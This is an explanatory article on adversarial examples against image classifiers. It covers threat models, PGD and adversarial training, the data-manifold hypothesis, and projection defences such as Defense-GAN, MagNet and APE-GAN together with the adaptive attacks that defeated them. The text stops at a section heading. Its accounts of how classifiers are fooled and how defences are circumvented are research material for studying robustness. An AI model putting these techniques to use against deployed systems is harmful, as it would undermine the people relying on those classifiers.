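# Manifold projection and compact latent clusters as defences against adversarial examples

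## What are adversarial examples, manifolds and latent clusters?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. For example, an attacker might change the grey levels of the pixels in a scan of a handwritten 3 by small, carefully chosen amounts. A person still reads a 3, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now outputs 8. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after making such images for every network and every sample they tried.

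Two families of defence use the geometry of the data. The first replaces the altered 3 with the nearest image that looks like natural handwriting, then classifies the replacement. The second leaves the image unchanged and trains the classifier to keep its internal description of the altered 3 among those of other threes. The second family grew partly out of the first, and papers in the two families use the word "latent" for different things.

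The effect of an adversarial change depends much more on its direction than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink). Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Noise of about 0.06, computed against the classifier, reduced its accuracy to 0%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With hundreds of pixels that sum is large, so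 the score can shift a lot even though no single pixel changes noticeably.

### The classifier and the attacker's limits

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, split a classifier into two parts, written $f = g \circ h$. The feature extractor $h$, which usually contains nearly all the layers, turns an image into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The final layer $g$ turns the feature vector into one score per class (ten for digits), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

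The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. It is usually cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class $y$. If the classifier gives the 3 a probability of 0.95 of being a 3, the loss is 0.05; if it gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. An attack changes the image to raise this loss, which the network's weights were trained to lower.

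The threat model defines what counts as "slightly", since without a limit the attacker could simply draw an 8. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the threat model as the set of valid images within a distance ε of the original. An adversarial example is any image in that set that the classifier gets wrong.

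Most papers measure the distance in one of two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common limit is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8. On MNIST the usual limit is a much looser 0.3. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it across the pixels. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) used an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5 on MNIST, which is enough to change all 784 pixels by about 0.054 each, or to turn two pixels from blank to full ink.

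Suppose that closing the two gaps that separate a 3 from an 8 takes a dozen pixels of full ink. The $\ell_2$ distance is then about 3.5, well over the limit of 1.5. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 also blocks this change, because the attacker may alter every pixel but can draw the missing strokes only in pale grey. Much looser $\ell_\infty$ limits stop making sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.

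A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence. A black-box attacker knows less, and often prepares the attack on a substitute network, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on others. Mądry and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 50.0% when they computed an attack on it directly, and to 64.2% when they computed the same attack on a separately trained copy.

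Access to the weights does not help an attacker much if they only run a standard attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using everything known about the defence and limited only by the threat model. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, with attacks that were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

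### PGD and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point inside the threat model and repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

For every pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether more ink or less would raise the loss. The attack moves each pixel by a small step α in that direction. The operation Π then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. (This is the $\ell_\infty$ version; for $\ell_2$ the attack takes a step of fixed length along the gradient itself.) On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε at 0.3. When the attack is run on the 3, a grey mottling spreads over the image while the probability of "3" falls and that of another digit, such as 8, rises. The fast gradient sign method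 (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε. The "projected" in PGD's name refers to Π, not to projection onto natural data, which is a defence.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and $S$ for the changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images under their original labels. The mottled 3, for example, goes back into training with the label 3. The cycle then repeats with new attacks, because the old ones were computed against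 the earlier weights.

The inner attack has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples at large ε, the networks overfitted to that narrow set and had no robustness to PGD. But adversarial training with strong attacks lowers clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, from 95.2% to 87.3% for their wide CIFAR-10 network.

### What a robust accuracy is worth

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly before any attack. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under attack, which depends on the attack used. If one attack fails on an image, a better one may still succeed within the same perturbation limit, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. The table gives the accuracy of the two adversarially trained networks from Mądry and colleagues, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The last row comes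 from later tests by Croce and Hein.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run (40 steps; 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, long run (100 steps with 20 restarts; 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack | 88.5% | 44.0% |

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020 so that a first test would not require tuning an attack by hand. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses from each other. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the classifier's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

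The variety of attacks matters because some defences leave an attack without useful gradients, a failure of evaluation known as gradient masking. Croce and Hein tested one such CIFAR-10 network, by Xiao and colleagues, which had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. FAB did not lower this accuracy, but Square Attack cut it to 20.44%, and all four attacks together cut it to 18.50%. The network's original paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper for 48 of 49 models, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

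Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. A defence can pass it and still fail against an attack designed for that defence. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* ranks models by AutoAttack but also invites adaptive attacks, partly to keep designers from fitting their defences to the test. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%; the best classifiers without any defence reach 99.5% clean accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) tests a fast form of adversarial training at the same 8/255 and reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

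### The data manifold and generators

An MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and almost all points in that space look like random noise. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke width and the roundness of a loop, so only a few directions away from a given 3 lead to another plausible 3. Researchers usually assume that natural data lie on or near a low-dimensional region of the space, called the data manifold. *Fortified Networks* (2018) traces the interest in manifold-based defences to the observation that adversarial examples often lie off this manifold, though some lie on it.

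Nobody can write a formula for the manifold of handwriting, so the defences use a learned substitute, a generator. This is a network $G$ that turns a short vector $z$, the latent code, into a realistic image $G(z)$. Jalal and colleagues call the generator a spanner. If $z$ has only a few dozen entries, the images $G$ can produce also form a thin region, and with good training that region lies close to the real data. For natural images, the code tends to capture meaningful factors; *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) mentions object features and illumination.

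*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. When the researchers moved in a straight line from one code to another, the output changed gradually from one digit into another.

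A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple probability distribution, so the decoder can act as a generator by turning a code drawn from that distribution into a new image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) describes small changes to a code that ruin the decoder's output.

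A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its trainers have added to images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many small steps. The basic form works on the full image throughout, so it has no short latent code, and the term "generator" fits it only loosely.

### Two meanings of "latent", two defences

The latent code $z$ and the feature vector $h(x)$ are both lists of numbers that describe an image, which is presumably why many papers call both of them latent. The generator $G$ turns any code into an image. A classifier's inner layers turn an image into a feature vector, but the classifier has no built-in way to turn features back into pixels. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), for instance, measures distances between the "latent representations" of natural and adversarial images, by which it means feature vectors. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020),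 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, confusingly call the feature extractor a "generator", although it generates no images.

Given the mottled 3 as input $x$, the manifold defence searches for the code $z^*$ that minimises $\|G(z) - x\|$ and passes $G(z^*)$ to the classifier in place of $x$. This replacement is called projection, and it is one kind of purification, which means cleaning an input at test time. If $G$ can produce threes and eights but no mottling, the nearest image it can produce should be a clean 3. The classifier can stay as it is.

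The cluster defence works with the feature vector and needs no generator. Bui and colleagues start from an earlier observation that an image and its adversarial version, almost identical as pixels, move further apart in the higher layers of a network. By the last layers, the features of the mottled 3 may lie among those of the eights, and $g$ then labels it an 8. They therefore add two penalties to adversarial training. The first enforces local compactness by keeping the features of the 3 close to those of its altered versions. On its own, this might let the features of the whole data set spread out and reduce accuracy with and without an attack. The second penalty therefore enforces global compactness, which keeps the features of all threes close together and far from those of the eights. Other methods give each class a reference point in feature space, the class centre, and pull the features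 of that class towards it.

Bui and colleagues list the defence by Jalal and colleagues among earlier defences that use a latent space. They object that Jalal and colleagues showed it to work on simple data such as MNIST but did not try it on CIFAR-10.

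## Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

Projection onto the data manifold makes sense as a defence only if adversarial examples lie off the manifold. According to the usual argument, training images cover only a thin region of input space, so training determines the classifier's outputs only in that region. An attack searches for misclassified inputs, so it moves the image out of the region. Moving the image back should then restore the correct label.

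Researchers discuss several versions of the off-manifold hypothesis. The weakest is that some adversarial examples lie off the manifold, which hardly anyone disputes. For example, grey mottling in the blank corners of a handwritten 3 makes an image that no pen would produce. A stronger version is that standard attacks such as PGD usually produce off-manifold images. The strongest is that the manifold contains no adversarial examples. Projection can be a complete defence only if the strongest version is true, because an adversarial example on the manifold is already its own nearest point, so projection returns it unchanged. Experiments support the claim about standard attacks, at least for ordinarily trained networks, but refute the strongest version.

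### How much does training leave open?

The corners of MNIST images show how training can leave a classifier unconstrained. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of the pixel it multiplies. If that pixel is zero in every training image, the weight gets no update from the data and keeps its random starting value, unless weight decay shrinks it. The weight does no harm on real digits, but an attacker can exploit it by adding grey to the corner.

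Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and the dimension of the input space makes two-layer networks more vulnerable to changes that point off the manifold, but does not affect their accuracy on the data. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a more general theorem by Anders and colleagues from 2020. For a smooth manifold of lower dimension than the space around it, there are functions that equal zero everywhere on the manifold but have gradients pointing off it, in a pattern that one can largely choose. Adding such a function to a classifier's scores would leave every prediction on the manifold unchanged but alter the predictions right beside it. The theorem shows only that such functions exist. According to the 2026 paper, a trained network's gradients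 off the manifold are not arbitrary, because the network's limited capacity and the training procedure constrain them too.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured what trained networks do with the open space. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class, such as cat, a probability above 90%. Many such searches gave them a sample of images that the network confidently labels as cats. They then estimated in how many directions the sample varies, using the participation ratio:

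$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the sample along its $j$-th principal axis. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one axis, and 3,072 if a sample of CIFAR-10-sized images varies equally along all 3,072 axes. For an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 for each class, and the sampled "cats" looked like noise. For natural images of a class, the ratio was about 10.

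The result also holds for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Its confident matches filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a prompt of random letters gave a region just as large as "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust. The measurement is somewhat circular, because each search starts from noise and stops at the first confident image, so samples from an easily fooled network stay close to that noise. Still, it's hard to explain these numbers unless the models give confident answers across almost all of input space, as the second step of the argument predicts.

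### Do attacked images look improbable?

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested the hypothesis with a PixelCNN, a density model that estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution. It predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities together to get the image's probability. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, with no information about the classifier or the attacks. Then they attacked a classifier with four methods, changing colour values by at most 8 out of 255.

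The attacked images typically had probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones. Song and colleagues judged each image by ranking its probability among those of the training images. Clean test images were spread almost evenly over the ranks, while attacked images were concentrated towards the bottom. The difference was clearest for attacks that make larger changes, such as FGSM and PGD, but it also appeared for two attacks that search for the smallest change that works.

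Song and colleagues chose a threshold of improbability that only 175 of 10,000 clean test images exceeded. After they added random noise of up to 8 per colour value, 9,874 images exceeded it. The classifier still got 87.3% of the noisy images right, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones. So moving an image out of the region of probable images isn't enough to fool a network, and the change also has to be in a direction that causes misclassification.

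Song and colleagues reply that the data do not guarantee this tolerance of noise. They describe an artificial classifier that copies the original on probable images and guesses at random on improbable ones. They estimate that it would score about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. Real networks do much better on noisy images, presumably because their architecture and training make their predictions extend smoothly beyond the data. Calling a trained network's behaviour off the manifold "unconstrained" is therefore an overstatement.

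Low probability under a PixelCNN is also only a proxy for distance from the manifold. The model assigns every possible image a nonzero probability, so it does not define a sharp boundary between images on the manifold and images off it.

### In which direction do attacks move?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by building FONTS, a data set with a known manifold. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. Every valid image comes from a known formula, so they could compute the distance from an attacked image to the manifold. They ran a PGD-style attack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 and searched for the valid image closest to each attacked image.

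The closest valid image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold nearly equalled the size of the perturbation. The attack had therefore moved away from the manifold at almost a right angle. The same pattern appeared on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where a flat space through each image's 50 nearest neighbours approximated the manifold around it.

They also give a short argument for why this should happen. Let $g(x)$ be the expected loss at image $x$, and suppose that training has made it constant on the manifold near $x$. Then for any nearby image $x'$ on the manifold,

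$$0 = g(x') - g(x) = \langle \nabla g(\xi),\, x' - x \rangle$$

for some point $\xi$ between the two. As $x'$ approaches $x$, the difference $x' - x$ turns into a direction along the manifold, and the gradient at $x$ must be perpendicular to it. This holds for every direction along the manifold, so a gradient attack starts by heading straight off it. The assumption of constant loss is reasonable where the classifier is reliably right. It fails near a mistake on the manifold, where the loss rises along the manifold as well.

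Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by splitting each PGD perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. In one example, the attack changed the predicted label from 8 to 2. The part along the manifold was small and darkened the strokes that close the loops of the 8, as a person might. The perpendicular part looked like noise. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part was almost enough to change the label by itself, while the part along the manifold hardly changed the scores.

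Their explanation is that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold, then bends it slightly to either side of the training images. The shortest way across the boundary is then a tiny step off the manifold. Adversarial training pushes the bends further out, so attacks on adversarially trained networks should run partly along the manifold. The finding that attacks run at right angles to the manifold therefore applies mainly to ordinarily trained networks.

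Researchers have also applied the hypothesis to feature vectors. *Fortified Networks* inserts small denoising networks between a classifier's layers, on the theory that the data manifold is flatter there and departures from it are easier to spot. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that, in a CLIP model, adversarial images had feature vectors with more of their length in directions that clean images rarely use. This is evidence about feature space, but a defence that projects pixels needs adversarial images to lie off the manifold in pixel space.

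### Errors on a manifold known exactly

None of this rules out errors on the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for such errors on a simple data set whose manifold is known exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point comes from.

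"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, and the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The paper then ran PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true class. The attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. That is less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres, and far less than the distance between typical data points. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

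The explanation is geometric. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong. To keep these errors as far as possible from a typical point, one would gather them in a cap around a pole. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so even a small cap has to reach nearly that far. Gilmer and colleagues show that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

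$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $n = 500$, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21, so removing 99.99% of the errors only doubles the distance. The networks they trained came close to this limit whatever their architecture.

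Errors on the manifold are avoidable, even here. A simpler network with an architecture suited to the problem learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes and it had adversarial examples.

The bound may not apply well to images, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. For MNIST, they constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The shape of the MNIST data would therefore allow much more robustness than networks achieve at that error rate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) similarly concludes that real classes are too tightly localised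 to satisfy the assumptions behind proofs of this type. Vulnerability still grew with image size in its experiments. On one data set, the average squared change per pixel that an attack needed fell about fifteenfold as resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper leaves open whether high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

### On-manifold errors in images

Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold errors in images. Their definition requires that the classifier gets the altered image wrong although the true class is still the most probable one under the real data distribution. An 8 that has become a 6 does not count. To find such images they changed the latent code instead of the pixels. For an image with code $z$ they solved

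$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(G(z+\zeta)),\, y\big)$$

with $\eta = 0.3$ and a separate generator $G$ for each class, so that the output should keep its label. On FONTS they used the true formula as the generator. They found on-manifold adversarial examples on every data set, though these were much harder to obtain than ordinary ones and usually changed the image more. One lost the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

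Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors found by deliberate search. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training images lowered both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST, but barely changed the success rate of attacks not confined to the manifold. The two kinds of adversarial example therefore seem to have different causes, and better accuracy on natural data helps only against the on-manifold kind.

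If on-manifold examples are test errors, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues found that it did when their generators were good. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports the same effect for a CLIP-based detector of AI-generated images. The attack changes the random starting point of an image generator and runs the whole generation process, so each example is a real output of the generator. Training on these examples raised average accuracy on the test sets from 79.19% to 94.63%, a much larger gain than training on pixel attacks gave.

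*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of attack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three training methods.

| Training | Clean | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| On pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| On latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |

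Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. But the last column doesn't measure robust accuracy at 8/255. Xiao and colleagues note that a small change in the code can change the image a lot, so these attacks reach images that the pixel threat model excludes.

Xiao and colleagues therefore also ran attacks with the same pixel limit in different directions. When they confined an attack on an ordinary network to the 500 directions in which images of the class vary most, accuracy fell to 12%. In the 500 directions of least variation, it fell to 22%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shamir and colleagues, who found that the on-manifold part of a perturbation did almost nothing. An unrestricted attack uses the most effective directions, but attacks confined to other directions may also work. A flat space of 500 dimensions is also a very loose approximation of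 the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have only about 20 degrees of freedom, so most points in the 500-dimensional space are not natural images.

### Does moving back restore the label?

The geometry of an ordinary attack on an ordinary network is encouraging for projection defences, because if the attack leaves the manifold at a right angle, the nearest point on the manifold is the original image. The FONTS experiment seems to confirm this, but Stutz and colleagues gave their search the correct letter and typeface and let it adjust only the position, size, slant and rotation. A defender doesn't know the letter and would have to search all ten, so the nearest valid image could belong to another class, particularly if the perturbation is large compared with the distance between classes.

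A defender also has to work with a learned manifold. *Fortified Networks* points out that a denoising network may not move distant points back to the data, because it was trained on few examples that far away. Projection also cannot repair errors on the manifold, such as those Jalal and colleagues found with a face generator.

An attacker who knows about the projection can also choose a perturbation based on where the image will end up after projection, instead of taking the shortest path off the manifold. Song and colleagues used their density model as a defence, moving each image towards more probable ones before classification. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports an adaptive attack that cut this defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

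## How does projection onto a learned manifold work, and why did it fail?

MagNet, APE-GAN, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, four defences from 2017 and 2018, used projection. They looked strong in their original tests, but adaptive attacks had defeated all of them by 2019. One reason is that a generator can itself produce images that the classifier gets wrong. Another is that the original tests often measured how hard it was to compute an attack through the projection, which is a poor guide to how many adversarial examples remain.

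### Defense-GAN step by step

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) first trains a GAN on clean images, without labels or adversarial examples. At test time, the defence projects the input $x$ by searching for the code $z^*$ that minimises $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$, the squared difference between the generated image $G(z)$ and $x$, summed over all pixels. No formula gives this minimum, so the defence approximates it by gradient descent, starting from a random code and adjusting it over $L$ steps to reduce the difference. Because the search can end in a poor local minimum, the defence runs it from $R$ random starting codes and keeps the closest result. The classifier then labels $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$.

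Suppose $x$ is the mottled 3. One starting code may produce a 7, which the descent makes more like the 3 but can't fully turn into it. Another start may end at a clean 3 of nearly the right shape. This image differs less from $x$, so it goes to the classifier. Accuracy depends heavily on the number of starts. With 100 steps per start, one MNIST classifier got about 70% of clean digits right after a single start and 99.7% after 20.

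The main experiments used $L = 200$ and $R = 10$. On MNIST, the paper's classifier A was 99.7% accurate with no attack. White-box FGSM with ε at 0.3 cut this to 21.7% without a defence, but only to 98.8% with Defense-GAN. Under the CW attack, which uses many steps to look for the smallest change that causes an error, accuracy with Defense-GAN was 98.9%. Samangouei and colleagues also gave the attacker the random starting codes. An adversarially trained version of the same classifier scored only 65.1% under FGSM and 7.7% under CW. This was a weak baseline, though, because its training used only FGSM examples, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that such training can leave a network with no robustness to PGD.

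Samangouei and colleagues also explain why projection should reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly. If a GAN has enough capacity and trains successfully, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one goes to zero. Projection would then leave clean digits almost unchanged, and the classifier would not need retraining.

### MagNet, APE-GAN and PixelDefend

An autoencoder can do the projection in a single pass, without a search. *MagNet* (2017), by Meng and Chen, trains autoencoders to reproduce clean images. One of them, the reformer, rebuilds the input and passes the result to the classifier. The reformer has only learned to rebuild clean digits, so it should rebuild the 3 without the mottling. Other autoencoders act as detectors and reject any image they reproduce badly. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains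 that the detectors are meant to catch large changes and the reformer to repair the small ones that get past them.

MagNet also relies on secrecy. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each test. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a training penalty that keeps the autoencoders different from one another, since a random choice among near-copies would hide nothing. Meng and Chen claimed protection only in what they call a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the classifier's weights and that MagNet is in use, but not the autoencoders' weights.

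*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) also cleans the image in one pass, but trains the cleaning network as the generator of a GAN. Instead of a random code, this generator takes an adversarial image as input and learns to turn it into one that the discriminator accepts as clean. This makes APE-GAN the only one of the four that needs adversarial examples for training, which it makes with FGSM. Shen and colleagues reported that it resisted five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

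PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses their PixelCNN density model instead of a latent code. It goes through the image pixel by pixel and changes each value to the most probable one within a small distance of the original. The result only approximates the most probable image within that distance, because the procedure never revises an earlier pixel. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinarily trained classifier, with changes of up to 8/255.

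Projection can also be used to detect adversarial examples. If the closest image that the generator can produce is far from $x$, $x$ is probably not a natural image. Samangouei and colleagues proposed flagging images whose remaining distance $\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2$ exceeds a threshold. This detected FGSM images well when the search used many steps and starting points, but very small changes were hard to detect without false alarms. Jalal and colleagues included the same check in Invert-and-Classify, a simple defence they built in order to attack it. It rejects an image whose distance from the generator's range exceeds a threshold, and classifies $G(z^*)$ otherwise. The check can't detect an adversarial example that the generator can produce, because an accurate search finds a remaining distance close to zero.

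### Why the defences looked strong

PGD and similar attacks need the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. With MagNet's reformer or APE-GAN, an attacker who knows the weights can treat the cleaning network and the classifier as one longer network and compute the gradient as usual. This is harder with Defense-GAN, where the pixels affect the prediction only through the outcome of the search, so the attacker has to work out how $z^*$ changes when a pixel changes.

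One way to do this is to write out every step of the search. With $E = \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$ and a step size of α, each step is $z_{t+1} = z_t - \alpha \nabla_z E(z_t, x)$. Differentiating with respect to the image gives

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial x} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial x\, \partial z}$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $E$ with respect to the code. By the end of 200 steps, the effect of the first step has passed through 199 of these matrices. If they mostly stretch vectors, the numbers explode. If they mostly shrink them, the early steps leave almost no trace. The calculation is expensive in both cases, and Samangouei and colleagues presented its difficulty as an advantage of their defence.

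*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, treats gradient masking as a flaw in the evaluation. When gradients are masked, adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient doesn't find them. The paper calls gradients "obfuscated" when the design of the defence makes masking inevitable. Causes include operations without a derivative, random choices at test time, and long chains of computation such as the search in Defense-GAN. Seven of the nine defences that the paper examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients.

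The paper also lists warning signs, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. This should never happen, because an attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them, but it does happen in Defense-GAN's own results. The table shows Defense-GAN's accuracy with classifier A on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small grey pictures of clothing. Samangouei and colleagues prepared the black-box attack on two substitute networks.

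| Attack (ε = 0.3) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None, classifier alone | 99.7% | 93.5% |
| White-box FGSM | 98.8% | 87.9% |
| Black-box FGSM, substitute B | 93.1% | 58.6% |
| Black-box FGSM, substitute E | 91.4% | 47.9% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the attacker who knew less did far more damage, which is a warning sign of masking. Another is an attack that fails despite having no limit on the size of the change, since a large enough change can turn a 3 into an 8. The CW attack penalises large changes but sets no limit on them, and it left 98.9% accuracy on MNIST. The effect of adding search steps was also suspicious. Accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200, which Samangouei and colleagues took as a sign of greater robustness. But they also explained the rise by the longer chain that the attacker has to differentiate through, which is a form of masking.

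### The attacks on MagNet and APE-GAN

Carlini and Wagner (2017) published the first re-evaluation, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, in November 2017. They accepted MagNet's grey-box setting and, without looking at the defender's autoencoders, trained 32 of their own and searched for changes that got past all of them at once. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so a change that gets past all 32 autoencoders is likely to get past the defender's as well.

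The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and all CIFAR-10 images, even though Carlini and Wagner picked at random which wrong label the classifier should give. MagNet made the attack slightly harder, raising the average $\ell_2$ size of the change from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN by applying an existing attack to the cleaning network and the classifier together. The attack succeeded on every image, and the defence increased the average change to MNIST images only from 2.04 to 2.17. The cleaning network actually moved the attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8, and it darkened faint lines that the attack had added. It had learned to clean FGSM examples, and its training presumably did not prepare it for images chosen to mislead it.

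Samangouei and colleagues considered MagNet the defence most similar to their own. They argued that theirs would be more robust, particularly to white-box attacks, because it finds the latent code by gradient descent rather than with an encoder.

### How Defense-GAN fell to 55%, then to 3%

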